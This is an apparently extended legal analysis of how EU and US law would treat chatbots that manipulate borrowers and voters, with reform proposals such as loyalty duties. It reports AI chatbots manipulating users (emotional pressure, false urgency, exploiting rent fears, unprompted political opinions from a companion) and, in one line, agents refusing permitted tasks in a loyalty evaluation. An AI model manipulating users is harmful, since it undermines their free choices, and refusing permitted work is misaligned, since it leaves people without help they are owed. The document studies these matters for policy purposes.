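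There is much less public evidence about how the chatbots argued. The Wisconsin chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant, and California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a chatbot. But vendors told NPR that their clients do not like to publicise their use of AI, and there is no public collection of the conversations that would show whether any chatbot exploited a voter's fears. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, an analysis for the Brennan Center, Bayar (2026) also warns that a chatbot may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse.

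#### Voters who ask a general chatbot

Many more people may encounter political persuasion by asking a chatbot for advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor, Spencer Pratt. Anthropic's chatbot Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another of Pratt's opponents. Brazil's election rules would forbid that answer, but the voter had asked for it and stated her goal. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and got basic facts about voting wrong.

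Campaigns have begun to study how to influence chatbots' answers about politics. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned research from Evertune, an AI-marketing platform, which estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics a week (NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*). A shoe company can use the same kind of analysis to learn how to make a chatbot recommend its shoes. If a campaign changes what it publishes so that chatbots will describe it more favourably, it pays the AI company nothing and the voter sees no sponsor.

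### What AI companies forbid

AI companies' own rules are often stricter about politics than about commerce. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban any use of its services for political campaigning or lobbying, so the campaign chatbot in the opening example would break them even if it were honest. The policies do not ban selling, so a lender may use OpenAI's models to promote loans, provided that it does not deceive or manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities.

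Anthropic used to restrict campaign material broadly, but relaxed its policy in September 2025. The policy still forbids deceiving voters or using personal profiles to target them, so it would allow a campaign to draft a speech but probably not to run a chatbot that adapts to each voter's worries. In finance, it forbids promoting payday loans and similar high-interest lending with the intent to exploit vulnerable people. This prohibition fits the loan chatbot well, though the lender could deny the intent. Google's December 2024 policy focuses on deceptive claims and impersonation, and does not ban campaigning itself.

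AI companies can enforce their terms quickly when a case is public. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, within days of his supporters launching it. But companies cannot easily police a campaign that runs an open model on its own computers, and the British experiments suggest that a small open model would persuade people about as well as some commercial models. Voters and borrowers also cannot directly enforce a company's terms, which the company can change at any time.

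AI companies disagree about how seriously to treat persuasion as a model risk. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its main safety framework and said it would rely on measures such as its ban on political campaigning with its models. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

#### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not show them near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics. Someone who asks about a candidate should therefore see no advert beside the answer. The policy's examples do not include debt, so they do not rule out showing an advert to someone who asks how to pay the rent.

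Meta sets a similar limit on the data it uses. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the adverts they see, except in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It says it does not use conversations about politics, religion, health or some other sensitive topics. Its list of excluded topics also omits money worries. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of adverts.

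These rules cover labelled adverts but give less protection against hidden promotion inside an answer, as in the e-book study. OpenAI's promise to keep advertising out of its answers would forbid such promotion in ChatGPT, but not in another company's shopping assistant.

### What a regulator could prove

Each method of study answers a different part of a legal test.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
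|---|---|---|
| A randomised trial, as in Hackenburg and colleagues | The average effect of a chatbot or technique | Who changed their mind because of it |
| A count of tactics in real conversations, as in De Freitas and colleagues' study of farewells | How often a product uses a tactic | Whether the tactic works |
| A test that removes one instruction, as in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study of Grok | Which design choice causes a slant | Whether the slant changes anyone's opinion |
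| A survey about imagined contact, as in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* | Whether people consider a practice acceptable | How they would respond to it |
| Figures from campaigns and vendors | How many people a chatbot reaches | What it says to them, and its effect |

Removing an instruction may be the most useful method for an inspector, because it needs no human participants and links the result to something the operator chose. Asking a model for its opinions is less reliable. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the views models expressed and the slant they introduced when editing other people's posts. For example, the models expressed a favourable view of atheism, but their edits slanted posts against it.

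A randomised trial can support conclusions about individuals if its effect is large enough. In the e-book study, 61.2% of people with the promoting chatbot chose a sponsored title, compared with 22.4% of those with the search engine. So at least 63% of the people who chose one through the chatbot (38.8 of every 61.2) would not have done so through the search engine. No one can tell which people they were, but a civil court that asks what is more likely than not could use that figure.

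The same calculation gives a campaign much more protection. If a chatbot raised a candidate's support from 40% to 44% in a trial, the result would show only that at least 4 of every 44 supporters, or about 9%, chose the candidate because of the chatbot. Those votes could decide a close election, even though the trial could not show that any particular supporter had probably been swayed.

No experiment, however large, can satisfy the AI Act's requirement of significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause real harm, so their participants risked only a small bonus.

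## Seven techniques compared in a sales chat and a campaign chat

An authority with good evidence that a chatbot changes people's decisions still needs a rule that forbids the chatbot's technique. For most of the seven techniques set out at the start, which rule applies depends on whether the chatbot is selling or campaigning.

Each cell below gives a verdict under the law in force in early December 2026, with the main provision behind it. "Disclosure required" means the operator may use the technique if it reveals the relevant fact. "Unclear" means a provision might apply but its scope is unsettled. A dagger (†) marks cells where the proposed Digital Fairness Act would change the rules. The American verdicts assume a federal election and a lender that is not a bank, because the FTC has no authority over banks. False urgency and pre-ticked choices have separate rows because different provisions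 apply to them. UCPD stands for the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and PAR for the Political Advertising Regulation.

| Technique | Loan chat, EU | Loan chat, US | Campaign chat, EU | Campaign chat, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim | Banned: UCPD, Art. 6 | Banned: FTC Act, s. 5 | Unclear: AI Act, Art. 5(1)(a) | Allowed: First Amendment |
| A false or hidden identity, including deepfakes | Banned: UCPD, Art. 6 | Banned: FTC Act, s. 5 | Disclosure required: AI Act, Art. 50 | Banned: 52 U.S.C. 30124 |
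| A hidden sponsor | Disclosure required: UCPD, Art. 7 | Disclosure required: FTC Act, s. 5 | Disclosure required: PAR, Art. 11 | Unclear: 52 U.S.C. 30120 |
| Tailoring to inferred traits | Unclear: Consumer Rights Directive, Art. 16e † | Unclear: 12 U.S.C. 5531 | Unclear: PAR, Art. 18 | Allowed: First Amendment |
| Emotional pressure on an attached user | Unclear: UCPD, Arts. 8–9 † | Unclear: 15 U.S.C. 45(n) | Unclear: AI Act, Art. 5(1)(a) | Allowed: no federal rule applies |
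| False urgency | Banned: UCPD, Annex I | Banned: FTC Act, s. 5 | Unclear: AI Act, Art. 5(1)(a) | Allowed: First Amendment |
| A pre-ticked choice | Banned: Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 15 † | Banned: FTC Act, s. 5 | Unclear: UCPD, Art. 2 | Unclear: state consumer law |
| Many accurate but selective claims | Disclosure required: Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 10 | Disclosure required: Truth in Lending Act | Allowed: lawful persuasion under the AI Act | Allowed: First Amendment |

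EU and US law give the same verdict on the loan chatbot in all eight rows, and neither plainly allows any of the techniques. They agree on the campaign chatbot in only two rows. For that chatbot, EU law bans none of the eight practices outright and its verdict on five is uncertain, while US law allows five.

American law is stricter than the EU's AI Act on one political technique. It bars a federal candidate's staff from sending out a deepfake of a rival quitting the race. The AI Act would allow the deepfake with a label, unless the ban on manipulation or a national law applied, but in practice the label would stop it from deceiving voters. The American ban mostly leaves independent groups free to send the same recording.

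The daggers all appear in one column because the Digital Fairness Act would apply only to traders. The verdict on pre-ticked extras would stay the same. Emotional pressure could become easier to punish because, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes, the new blacklist would include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. If a companion chatbot pleaded three times with a user who had already refused a loan, that might then break the rules regardless of how attached the user was.

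### False claims

In the United States, the law treats the two settings most differently when a chatbot makes false claims. The FTC can act on the loan chatbot's false "no fees" claim even if nobody at the lender knew about it. If the campaign chatbot falsely says a rival voted to cut pensions, the rival's main option is to sue for defamation. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later rulings, the rival must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

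That is hard to prove when nobody at the campaign read the sentence before the voter did, so the campaign has a strong defence that the lender doesn't have. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The rival would also have to find out about the claim, which the chatbot may have made to only one voter.

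In the EU, the size of the gap varies by country because national law governs most campaign conduct. In France, for example, a judge can order a halt to false claims in the three months or so before a national vote, and must decide within 48 hours. The claims must be likely to affect the fairness of the vote, and someone must be spreading them deliberately, on a large scale, by artificial or automated means, and through a public online service. A chatbot is automated, but a private conversation with one may not count as public, and a claim the model made up may not count as deliberate.

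### Tailoring to inferred traits

EU law can be stricter about tailored messages from a campaign than from a lender. A campaign needs a woman's explicit consent to use her data for political advertising, such as a text about burglaries sent because its model has guessed that she lives alone and is afraid. A lender that times an offer for the night before her rent is due can argue that it has a legitimate interest in marketing. The GDPR accepts this as a possible ground for using data without consent, though she can object and make the lender stop.

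The campaign's breach is also easier to prove. If the campaign has no record of her consent, the authority has most of what it needs. To prove a breach by the lender, the authority would have to show that the timing was likely to distort her decision, or that the lender knew of her misfortune and exploited it. The main uncertainty in the case against the campaign is whether replies within a chat count as targeting.

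Lenders face one rule that campaigns don't. Since June 2026, Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive, the EU's law on consumer contracts, has covered financial services sold at a distance. It forbids traders from designing or operating online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its wording is close to that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 16e applies to the lender's own website. It is unclear whether a chatbot's timing and choice of words count as part of an interface's design. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Digital Fairness Act would merge Article 16e into the new general rule on interfaces.

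The same GDPR fairness principle applies to both chatbots. It prohibits using personal data in ways that are misleading, unexpected or unjustifiably harmful to the person concerned. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the GDPR lacks the high threshold of the AI Act's ban on manipulation, so it can apply where the ban does not. Ireland's data protection authority has already found that TikTok's interface design breached the principle by nudging children towards public accounts, though TikTok is challenging that decision in court.

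In a 2019 statement on political campaigns, the European Data Protection Board warned about tools that infer people's moods and "points of leverage". The guess about overdue rent gives both chatbots such a point of leverage. But the fairness principle governs the use of data, so it would not stop a chatbot that sent the same frightening message to everyone.

American law reverses this order and is more likely to restrict the lender than the campaign. The Dodd-Frank Act's ban on abusive practices might cover the lender's timing. No federal rule covers the campaign's timing, and a new rule would have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

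### Pre-ticked boxes

Consumer law can apply to a campaign that uses a pre-ticked donation box, because the supporter loses money. From 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (Directive (EU) 2023/2225) specifically bars lenders from treating a default option as agreement to buy extras such as payment insurance. The directive gives pre-ticked boxes as only one example of a default option, so its wording could also cover a chatbot that writes, "I've added payment cover, just tell me if you don't want it."

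EU consumer law is harder to apply to a donation form preset to repeat monthly, because the donor does not buy anything. A supporter has a much stronger claim to a refund if they order a campaign T-shirt and the form adds a pre-ticked donation. The campaign is then acting as a trader, and Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive entitles buyers to a refund of extra payments that a trader obtained through a default option.

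In the United States, the ruling in WinRed's case lets at least some states investigate donation pages under their general consumer laws. California's campaign finance law regulates recurring contributions more directly, whether or not the donor counts as a consumer. Campaigns there must get the donor's affirmative consent, and leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not count.

The Digital Fairness Act's proposed ban on pre-ticked add-ons would do nothing for a donor who had not bought anything.

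### Accurate but selective claims

No body of law deals well with a chatbot that overwhelms people with true statements. Thirty accurate claims about a loan's speed can be illegal because of what they leave out. EU lenders must state the total cost before the borrower is bound, and the American Truth in Lending Act requires lenders to disclose the annual percentage rate and the finance charge. But a lender could try to comply by stating the cost once, after the thirty claims.

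In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive partly addresses that. It also counts unclear or untimely disclosure of important information as an omission, so an authority could argue that the cost was disclosed too late. But none of these laws limits the number of claims or requires a balance between favourable and unfavourable ones. Supplying facts is therefore among the least regulated methods, even though it has some of the best evidence behind it, having been the most effective approach in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political issues.

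Lawmakers can require lenders to state a loan's total cost, calculated with a standard formula. No such figure exists for a candidate, so an official would have to decide which of the candidate's votes a campaign chatbot must mention.

### A company's advertisement on a ballot measure

So far, one chatbot has only sold and the other has only campaigned. Now suppose the lender's chatbot tells customers that a ballot measure to cap interest rates would end loans like theirs, and urges them to vote against it.

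In the EU, this would be political advertising as well as marketing. According to a recital in the Political Advertising Regulation, the rules cover commercial advertising "liable and designed to influence" a referendum, but companies may promote themselves through their social commitments. The rules clearly cover an open appeal to vote no. A borderline case would be a lender saying, in the month of the vote, only that everyone deserves access to credit.

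The advertising industry worries about such borderline cases. The European Commission's draft guidance tells authorities to combine factors, such as timing and audience, when one or a few do not establish a clear link to a vote. EASA (2026), the alliance of Europe's advertising self-regulators, reads this as an intention to find a link and fears that brands will stop supporting social causes in public. The objection is only partly convincing, because Article 8 of the regulation itself requires authorities to consider all of a message's features. Still, the lender would have trouble knowing in advance whether its slogan counted as political advertising.

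As with a party's chatbot, the message needs a label only if the lender pays another company to deliver it. Liberties (2025) interprets in-house messages as political advertising with fewer duties, but told the Commission that the guidance was unclear on this.

American courts would give the appeal to vote no the strong protection of political speech, even though it comes from a lender. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending money to influence most ballot measures. But a company cannot protect a sales claim by attaching it to a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations, made to customers to promote sales, could be commercial speech even during a public controversy.

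One chat message could therefore contain both political and commercial speech. "Vote no on the cap" is political. "Borrow now, because this rate ends on election day" is a sales claim, and if it is false, consumer law applies to it in the EU and the United States. The speaker, listener and technique are the same in both sentences, but the legal result depends on what each sentence is about.

### A companion that volunteers a political opinion

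In another case, a companion chatbot has talked to a user about her rent for months. One evening it says, unprompted, that it would feel safer if she voted for a particular candidate. No party paid for this, and nobody at the company planned it.

This message is probably not political advertising under EU law, because the company is not a political actor and nobody designed the message to influence the vote. The AI Act's ban covers unplanned influence only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. New York's and California's laws on companion chatbots do not restrict the opinions a chatbot expresses.

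The result would be similar if the companion had spontaneously recommended a loan. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to traders who promote their own products or act on another trader's behalf, and a company whose companion gives an unpaid, unplanned tip does neither. In *RLvS* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the directive could not be used against the publisher of a free newspaper, even over sponsored articles, because the articles promoted other companies' products rather than its own. Persuasion that nobody planned or paid for can therefore fall outside both consumer law and election law.

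Small changes in the facts would change this result. In the EU, the opinion would probably count as political advertising if a party had paid for it or the company had ordered it, though only the paid version would need a label. If the companion used politics to keep her talking, consumer law could apply to the time she spent on the app, because continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues describe the Digital Fairness Act's clause on this as clarifying how people already interpret the directive, so an authority would not have to wait for the new law.

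### A general assistant with a hidden sponsor

A user asks a general-purpose assistant how to pay the rent, then asks which candidate would do the most about rents. A lender has secretly paid to be mentioned in the first answer, and a political party has secretly paid to be mentioned in the second.

EU law requires disclosure of both payments, even if neither answer contains anything false. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists search results that hide paid placements. If a chatbot's answer does not count as a search result, the E-Commerce Directive still requires online commercial messages to be identifiable as such. The party's paid mention must be labelled as political advertising.

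In the United States, the FTC could treat the hidden loan advert as deceptive. It might also treat the party's payment as a deception of the company's users. Federal election law requires a disclaimer on messages that a political committee pays to place on someone else's website. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a payment to slant the assistant's own answers.

The company might reply that its answer presented the facts. Liberties criticised the European Commission's draft guidance for using the term "objective presentation" without explaining who would judge objectivity. When a party has paid, authorities can largely avoid that question, because the payment is strong evidence that the answer is advertising.

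Disclosure rules are harder to apply when a campaign or lender pays a consultancy to rewrite its web pages for chatbots, rather than paying the assistant's provider, because the provider then has no sponsor to disclose.

### Which facts decide the result

Five kinds of fact explain most of these results.

| Fact | A result that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Who speaks | A rival candidate's staff may not send the deepfake in a federal race, but an independent group may be free to |
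| Who receives money | A party's payment to the assistant's provider requires a label in the EU, while its payment to a web consultancy does not |
| The medium | EU law requires a label on a deepfake of a rival, but not on a false claim about the rival in a chatbot's text |
| The type of harm | A supporter tricked into large repeat donations has suffered financial harm under the AI Act, while a voter tricked into changing sides may have suffered none |
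| Whose data the operator used, and with what consent | A campaign that targets a frightened voter without explicit consent breaks EU law, whatever it tells her |

The technique alone decides the result in only two rows of the main comparison, and only for the loan in the EU. A lender there may not use a false deadline or a pre-ticked box for insurance, and the authority does not have to show that either one influenced anybody. California has a similar but narrow rule for political campaigns, which covers recurring donations. In both settings, the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires a distorted decision and significant harm as well as a particular kind of technique.

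An operator can therefore sometimes change its legal position without changing the message voters receive. A European campaign that moves its chatbot from a contractor to its own staff no longer has to label it as political advertising. An American campaign that leaves a deepfake to an independent group may avoid the federal ban.

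## Proposals for one definition covering both settings

None of the main reform proposals offers a single definition of manipulation that works in both commerce and politics. Such a definition would have to cover both the loan chatbot and the campaign chatbot, survive review by American and European courts, and forbid conduct that a regulator could prove with evidence it can obtain. Broad definitions cover both chatbots but would probably fail in American courts if a campaign challenged them. Narrow definitions are safer in court, but most don't cover a chatbot that exploits a real worry about the rent without lying.

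The table puts these three questions to ten designs, including some whose supporters don't want a single definition.

| Design | Does it cover both chatbots? | Would it survive in court? | Could a regulator prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting harm to democratic choice under the AI Act | Yes | Possibly in Europe, not in the US | Only as an average effect on voters |
| Banning manipulative conversation | Yes, if it binds more than traders | Yes for sales; doubtful for campaigns | Partly, from chat logs |
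| A list of techniques that a regulator can update | Depends on the entries | Yes for sales; for campaigns, only if the entries are neutral | Yes, from chat logs |
| A right against the worst manipulation | Only if someone loses money unawares | Yes | Yes |
| A duty of loyalty | Only if the chatbot invites trust | Probably, if it targets conflicts of interest | Yes, with payment records |
| Limits on using personality profiles | Partly | Yes in Europe, uncertain in the US | Hard if the model stores no profile |
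| Testing before release | Indirectly | Yes in Europe, uncertain in the US | Yes, if nobody ran the tests |
| Narrow bans on election deception | No | Yes | The falsehood, but rarely the intent |
| Duties on distributors | Only if another company carries the messages | Yes in Europe, uncertain in the US | Yes, from the distributor's records |
| Sponsor notices and records | Only the campaign's, as proposed | Probably | Yes |

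### Changing the AI Act's harm test

The AI Act's ban on manipulation already applies to both selling and campaigning, so the smallest reform would be to change its requirement of significant harm. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, proposed extending the ban in the first draft to cover harm to society and techniques that are not subliminal. Legislators partly adopted these changes, but the final ban does not mention harm to society.

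Changing "significant harm" to "harm" would help borrowers who each lose €30 but would do little for the voter. To cover the campaign chatbot, the clause would have to name the interest at stake, for example "significant harm, including the distortion of a person's choice in an election or referendum". Supporters could argue that this only spells out what the Act is for. The European Partnership for Democracy points out in *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that the Act's stated aims include protecting democracy and the rights in the EU's Charter, among them the right to vote in European Parliament elections.

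But the ban already requires a distorted decision. If a distorted vote also counts as the harm, an authority would no longer have to prove harm separately, and that requirement is mostly what keeps the ban from covering ordinary campaigning. Officials would have to decide which arguments had impaired voters' judgement and which had simply persuaded them. An American court would almost certainly reject such a law, given Judge Mendez's ruling on California's deepfake law. A European court might accept a version limited to threats and to falsehoods about how to vote, but that version would not cover the line about rent.

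### Extending interface rules to conversation

Several laws already ban interfaces that manipulate people, and a legislature could extend their wording to what a chatbot says. The clause might read: "Nobody may design, train or instruct an AI system so that its conversation deceives or manipulates people, or materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions."

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the digital rights group CDT, supplies a taxonomy for such a rule. It sorts dark patterns into five groups, including the exploitation of a user's data and the chatbot's memory, false emotional connection, and coercive ways of charging money. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill for American legislatures, defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy", but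 uses this definition only to invalidate consent that a company obtained through a dark pattern.

Extending the rule from interface design to conversation changes what officials have to judge. A regulator can object to a hidden "refuse" button without taking a view on what the user should choose. In a conversation, the design and the argument are often the same words, so a regulator who objects to the campaign chatbot's design is often also objecting to its case for the candidate.

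Vagueness is also a problem, because campaigners who can't tell what a law forbids may avoid legitimate arguments. *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens* criticizes amendments to the draft Act for mentioning "personality traits" six times without defining them, and calls for technical definitions based on psychology. Better definitions would help a lender's lawyers more than they would help in politics, where people disagree about which fears are reasonable.

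A narrower clause could apply to both chatbots by covering only conduct unrelated to the message, such as continuing after the user has asked to stop. American courts accept rules on the manner of speech more readily than rules on its content, and a breach would be visible in the chat log. The clause would cover some of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps, whether a chatbot used them to promote a loan or a candidate, but the line about rent would remain legal in both chats.

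### A list that a regulator can update

Listing banned techniques reduces vagueness, because each entry describes a particular practice. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that European consumer law often already banned deceptive designs, but that they spread anyway because regulators needed a complex assessment to establish unfairness in each case. A clause covering both commerce and politics could read: "No AI system may use a technique listed in the annex, which the regulator may amend."

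The federal version of the model bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), would allow the FTC to write rules on which chatbot features are too dangerous for minors. Winters and colleagues would let state attorneys general decide which risks companies must measure. Both texts would let a regulator respond to new practices without waiting for the legislature, though neither contains a general list of banned techniques.

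In politics, such a power is the most worrying part of the design. Most state attorneys general are elected politicians, and one of them could add a rival party's favourite technique to the list shortly before an election. Existing lists are also too broad to adopt. Smith and colleagues' interface flags 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority, so a ban based on its list would make it illegal to praise voters or quote a general's endorsement.

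A legislature could instead write a short list of practices for both settings and let the regulator add entries only for commerce. The shared list would cover practices that officials can check without judging an argument, such as a hidden sponsor, a false identity, a false deadline or a pre-ticked payment. An inspector could prove most of these from the chat and the operator's accounts. Akbulut and colleagues' results suggest, however, that any list would miss some chatbots that influence people in other ways.

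The case for a longer commercial list is also easier to make with numbers, because consumer losses can be estimated in money and there is no comparable way to value votes in money. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the European Commission estimates that its proposed Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including lost time.

### A right against the worst manipulation

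In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Cass Sunstein (2025) supports a general moral right against manipulation but warns that a legal right could be too vague and too broad. He would have the law begin by prohibiting only the most egregious practices, arguing that some manipulators are thieves who take people's money and time without consent.

*Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (The Guardian, 2025) describes the worst cases of manipulation as those in which people do not clearly understand that they are committing themselves to certain terms, and would have refused if they had. A clause based on the article's main example would forbid billing people under terms they did not actively accept, unless they would clearly have agreed if asked.

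This would apply to payment insurance that the loan chatbot added by default and to a monthly donation that the campaign chatbot added the same way. Courts in the US and Europe would probably accept it, and bank records would help prove a breach. But it would not cover either chatbot's use of the rent, because a borrower who reads the full price and then signs out of fear still knows the terms, and a voter has not agreed to any terms.

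Sunstein compares the proposal to that for a right to privacy, which two American lawyers made in 1890 without knowing the right's full scope. He calls applying the new right to politics "a more delicate matter". An argument in his earlier article, *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), suggests why. He observes that manipulation replaces the choices of the people directly affected, who probably know their own situation best, with the choices of outsiders. This applies well to a loan, whose cost falls mainly on the borrower, but less well to a vote, which affects everyone and on which voters may know no more than the people trying to persuade them.

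### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and financial trustees owe a duty of loyalty, which means they must put their clients' interests before their own. Several American proposals would impose a similar duty on companies that provide AI assistants.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026. The June draft would bar an agent from managing a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense, causes foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. Users could not waive these duties. The agent would have to keep records of its actions, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

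The bill would cover neither of the example chatbots. It applies to software that a user has authorised to deal with a large online platform, but the lender and the campaign each use a chatbot to deal with the user on their own behalf. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the draft as consumer protection for e-commerce. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expects sellers to respond by trying to influence agents instead of people, and thinks the boundary between advertising to an agent and interfering with it will be hard to police.

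The North Carolina General Assembly's bill *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026) goes much further. It would bar providers from designing chatbots to influence users towards results "against the best interests of trusting parties", who include any user who gives the provider personal information. It would apply to anyone who provides chatbot services in the state and has either annual revenue above $100,000 or more than 5,000 monthly US users. Read literally, the bill covers the lender, and also a campaign if donations count as revenue or enough voters use its chatbot. The state senate referred it to its rules committee in May 2026. An amendment to another bill, the North Carolina General Assembly's *House Bill 301* (2026), would also create a duty of loyalty for chatbots.

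The phrase "best interests" is difficult to apply in politics. A court can work out whether a loan was bad for a borrower, but in the case of the campaign chatbot it would have to decide which candidate was better for the voter, and no court in the United States or Europe should accept that task.

Loyalty works better as a rule about conflicts of interest. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) take this approach in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief. They would require developers and deployers to disclose commercial ties and would forbid them to steer users towards partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They do not think disclosure is enough, because a user may never see the options an agent passed over. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with a user's authority, starting in fields such as health and finance.

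In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks bases the duty on trust instead. Whether the duty arises would depend on how a company designs and markets a system, how the system presents itself, and how much people rely on it. A lender's chatbot that posed as a budgeting helper could owe its users loyalty, as could a campaign's chatbot that posed as a neutral voting guide. A court could find the campaign disloyal for concealing the chatbot's partisanship, without judging whether its candidate deserved to win. But an openly partisan chatbot doesn't invite that kind of trust, so the campaign chatbot in the opening example would owe the voter no duty of loyalty.

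Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot see most breaches and would usually lose little from each, which makes private lawsuits a weak remedy. A regulator would need contracts, payment records and the system's instructions. Tests can help it decide where to look. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* checks agents against fiduciary duties in 47 scenarios, but warns that the pass rates describe only those scenarios. In some, an agent failed by refusing a task it had permission to do, so a strict loyalty test could reward agents for being unhelpful.

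### Limits on profiling and duties to test

Winters and colleagues' bill would forbid chatbot providers from using any classification of a user's personality or behaviour beyond what the user's request requires. The rule would apply to political campaigns as well as lenders, because it is not limited to advertising and a provider is anyone who makes a chatbot available. The bill's separate ban on using chats to choose advertisements covers only goods and services.

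However, being behind on the rent is neither a personality trait nor clearly a behavioural one. A language model can also respond to signs of anxiety in a conversation without creating a classification that an inspector could find. In the United States, the rule would face the objection that defeated Vermont's limits on prescription data, though applying to all chatbots would help it withstand that objection. Even if courts upheld the rule, it might not reduce persuasion much, since experiments have found only small effects from tailoring messages.

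Other proposals would require testing. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would mandate secure testing of advanced models before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The U.S. House bill would make providers check their chatbots every month for several risks, including emotional dependence. Neither explicitly requires a test for manipulation. A clause requiring one could read: "Nobody may release a conversational AI system without testing whether it manipulates people about money and about politics, and correcting any problems the tests find."

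A lender or campaign can give a model new instructions after its developer has tested it thoroughly, so the clause would have to make any operator that changes the system's purpose test it again. The House bill exempts chatbots that can't discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose, and might therefore cover a chatbot that discusses anything voters raise but not one that discusses only loans.

Testing would matter if a rule on manipulation depended on whether the operator had taken enough care, which is easier to prove than what happened in a voter's mind. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German advocacy group, proposed a similar approach when the EU considered banning AI systems that create sexualised deepfakes without consent. It argued that the law should target systems without reasonable safeguards instead of all image generators. American courts might still object to the reporting such a rule would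 involve. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online services report on the risk of children seeing harmful content, because the requirement made companies give opinions about speech.

### Narrow bans on election deception

Some writers think a single definition is the wrong aim. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argue that conduct that is lawful without AI should generally stay lawful with it, and that using AI should not excuse conduct that is already illegal. They also doubt that legislators can define AI well, because a liar can evade a narrow definition by switching to another tool, and a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing.

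They would ban particular deceptions that do concrete harm: lying about when, where and how to vote, impersonating candidates or officials, inventing endorsements, and hiding who paid for a message. A ban would apply only if the speaker knew the statement was false and intended to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The bans would cover the period shortly before an election and apply mainly to campaigns and the people they pay, with exceptions for parody and news reporting. They prefer disclosure to a ban where disclosure would be enough.

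Their example of good drafting is a 2019 Texas law, which covers fabricated videos distributed in the 30 days before an election with intent to deceive and to hurt a candidate or affect the result. It is still in force, but they concede that it has not faced the kind of challenge that defeated California's law. A Texas appeals court has also struck down a broader provision of the same statute.

This design is the most likely to survive in American courts, and officials enforcing it would rarely have to judge a political argument. It could cover a false polling date given by the campaign chatbot, but prosecutors could rarely show that anyone intended the falsehood. The intent requirement would also give campaigns a reason not to check what their chatbots say. A legislature could reduce that problem by also punishing campaigns that recklessly leave a chatbot unchecked, though this would make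 the law easier to challenge.

Powers Gardner and Cleland describe most of the dangers as "old evils wearing new clothes". That is true of forged endorsements and false polling dates, but less true of private conversations that software adapts to each person's fears and holds with 100,000 people, which no campaign could have afforded with human canvassers. Their proposal covers neither these conversations nor anything the lender does. They see this as an advantage, since consumer law already deals with the lender and they don't want the state to police political truth.

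### Duties on distributors and signals for voters

In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Huang and Liu reject rules aimed at speakers and content for two independent reasons. First, most existing state laws will fail under the First Amendment. Second, watermarks, tools that detect AI-written text, and records of where a file came from cannot reliably identify AI-made election content at scale, and they fail where they are most needed for enforcement. Huang and Liu would instead give voters "resilience signals" to help them judge what they see, and place duties on the companies that distribute content.

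The technical objection is strong for rules on anonymous deepfakes. It is weaker for rules on chatbots whose operators are known, because a regulator can ask the campaign for its records instead of trying to detect AI from the text alone.

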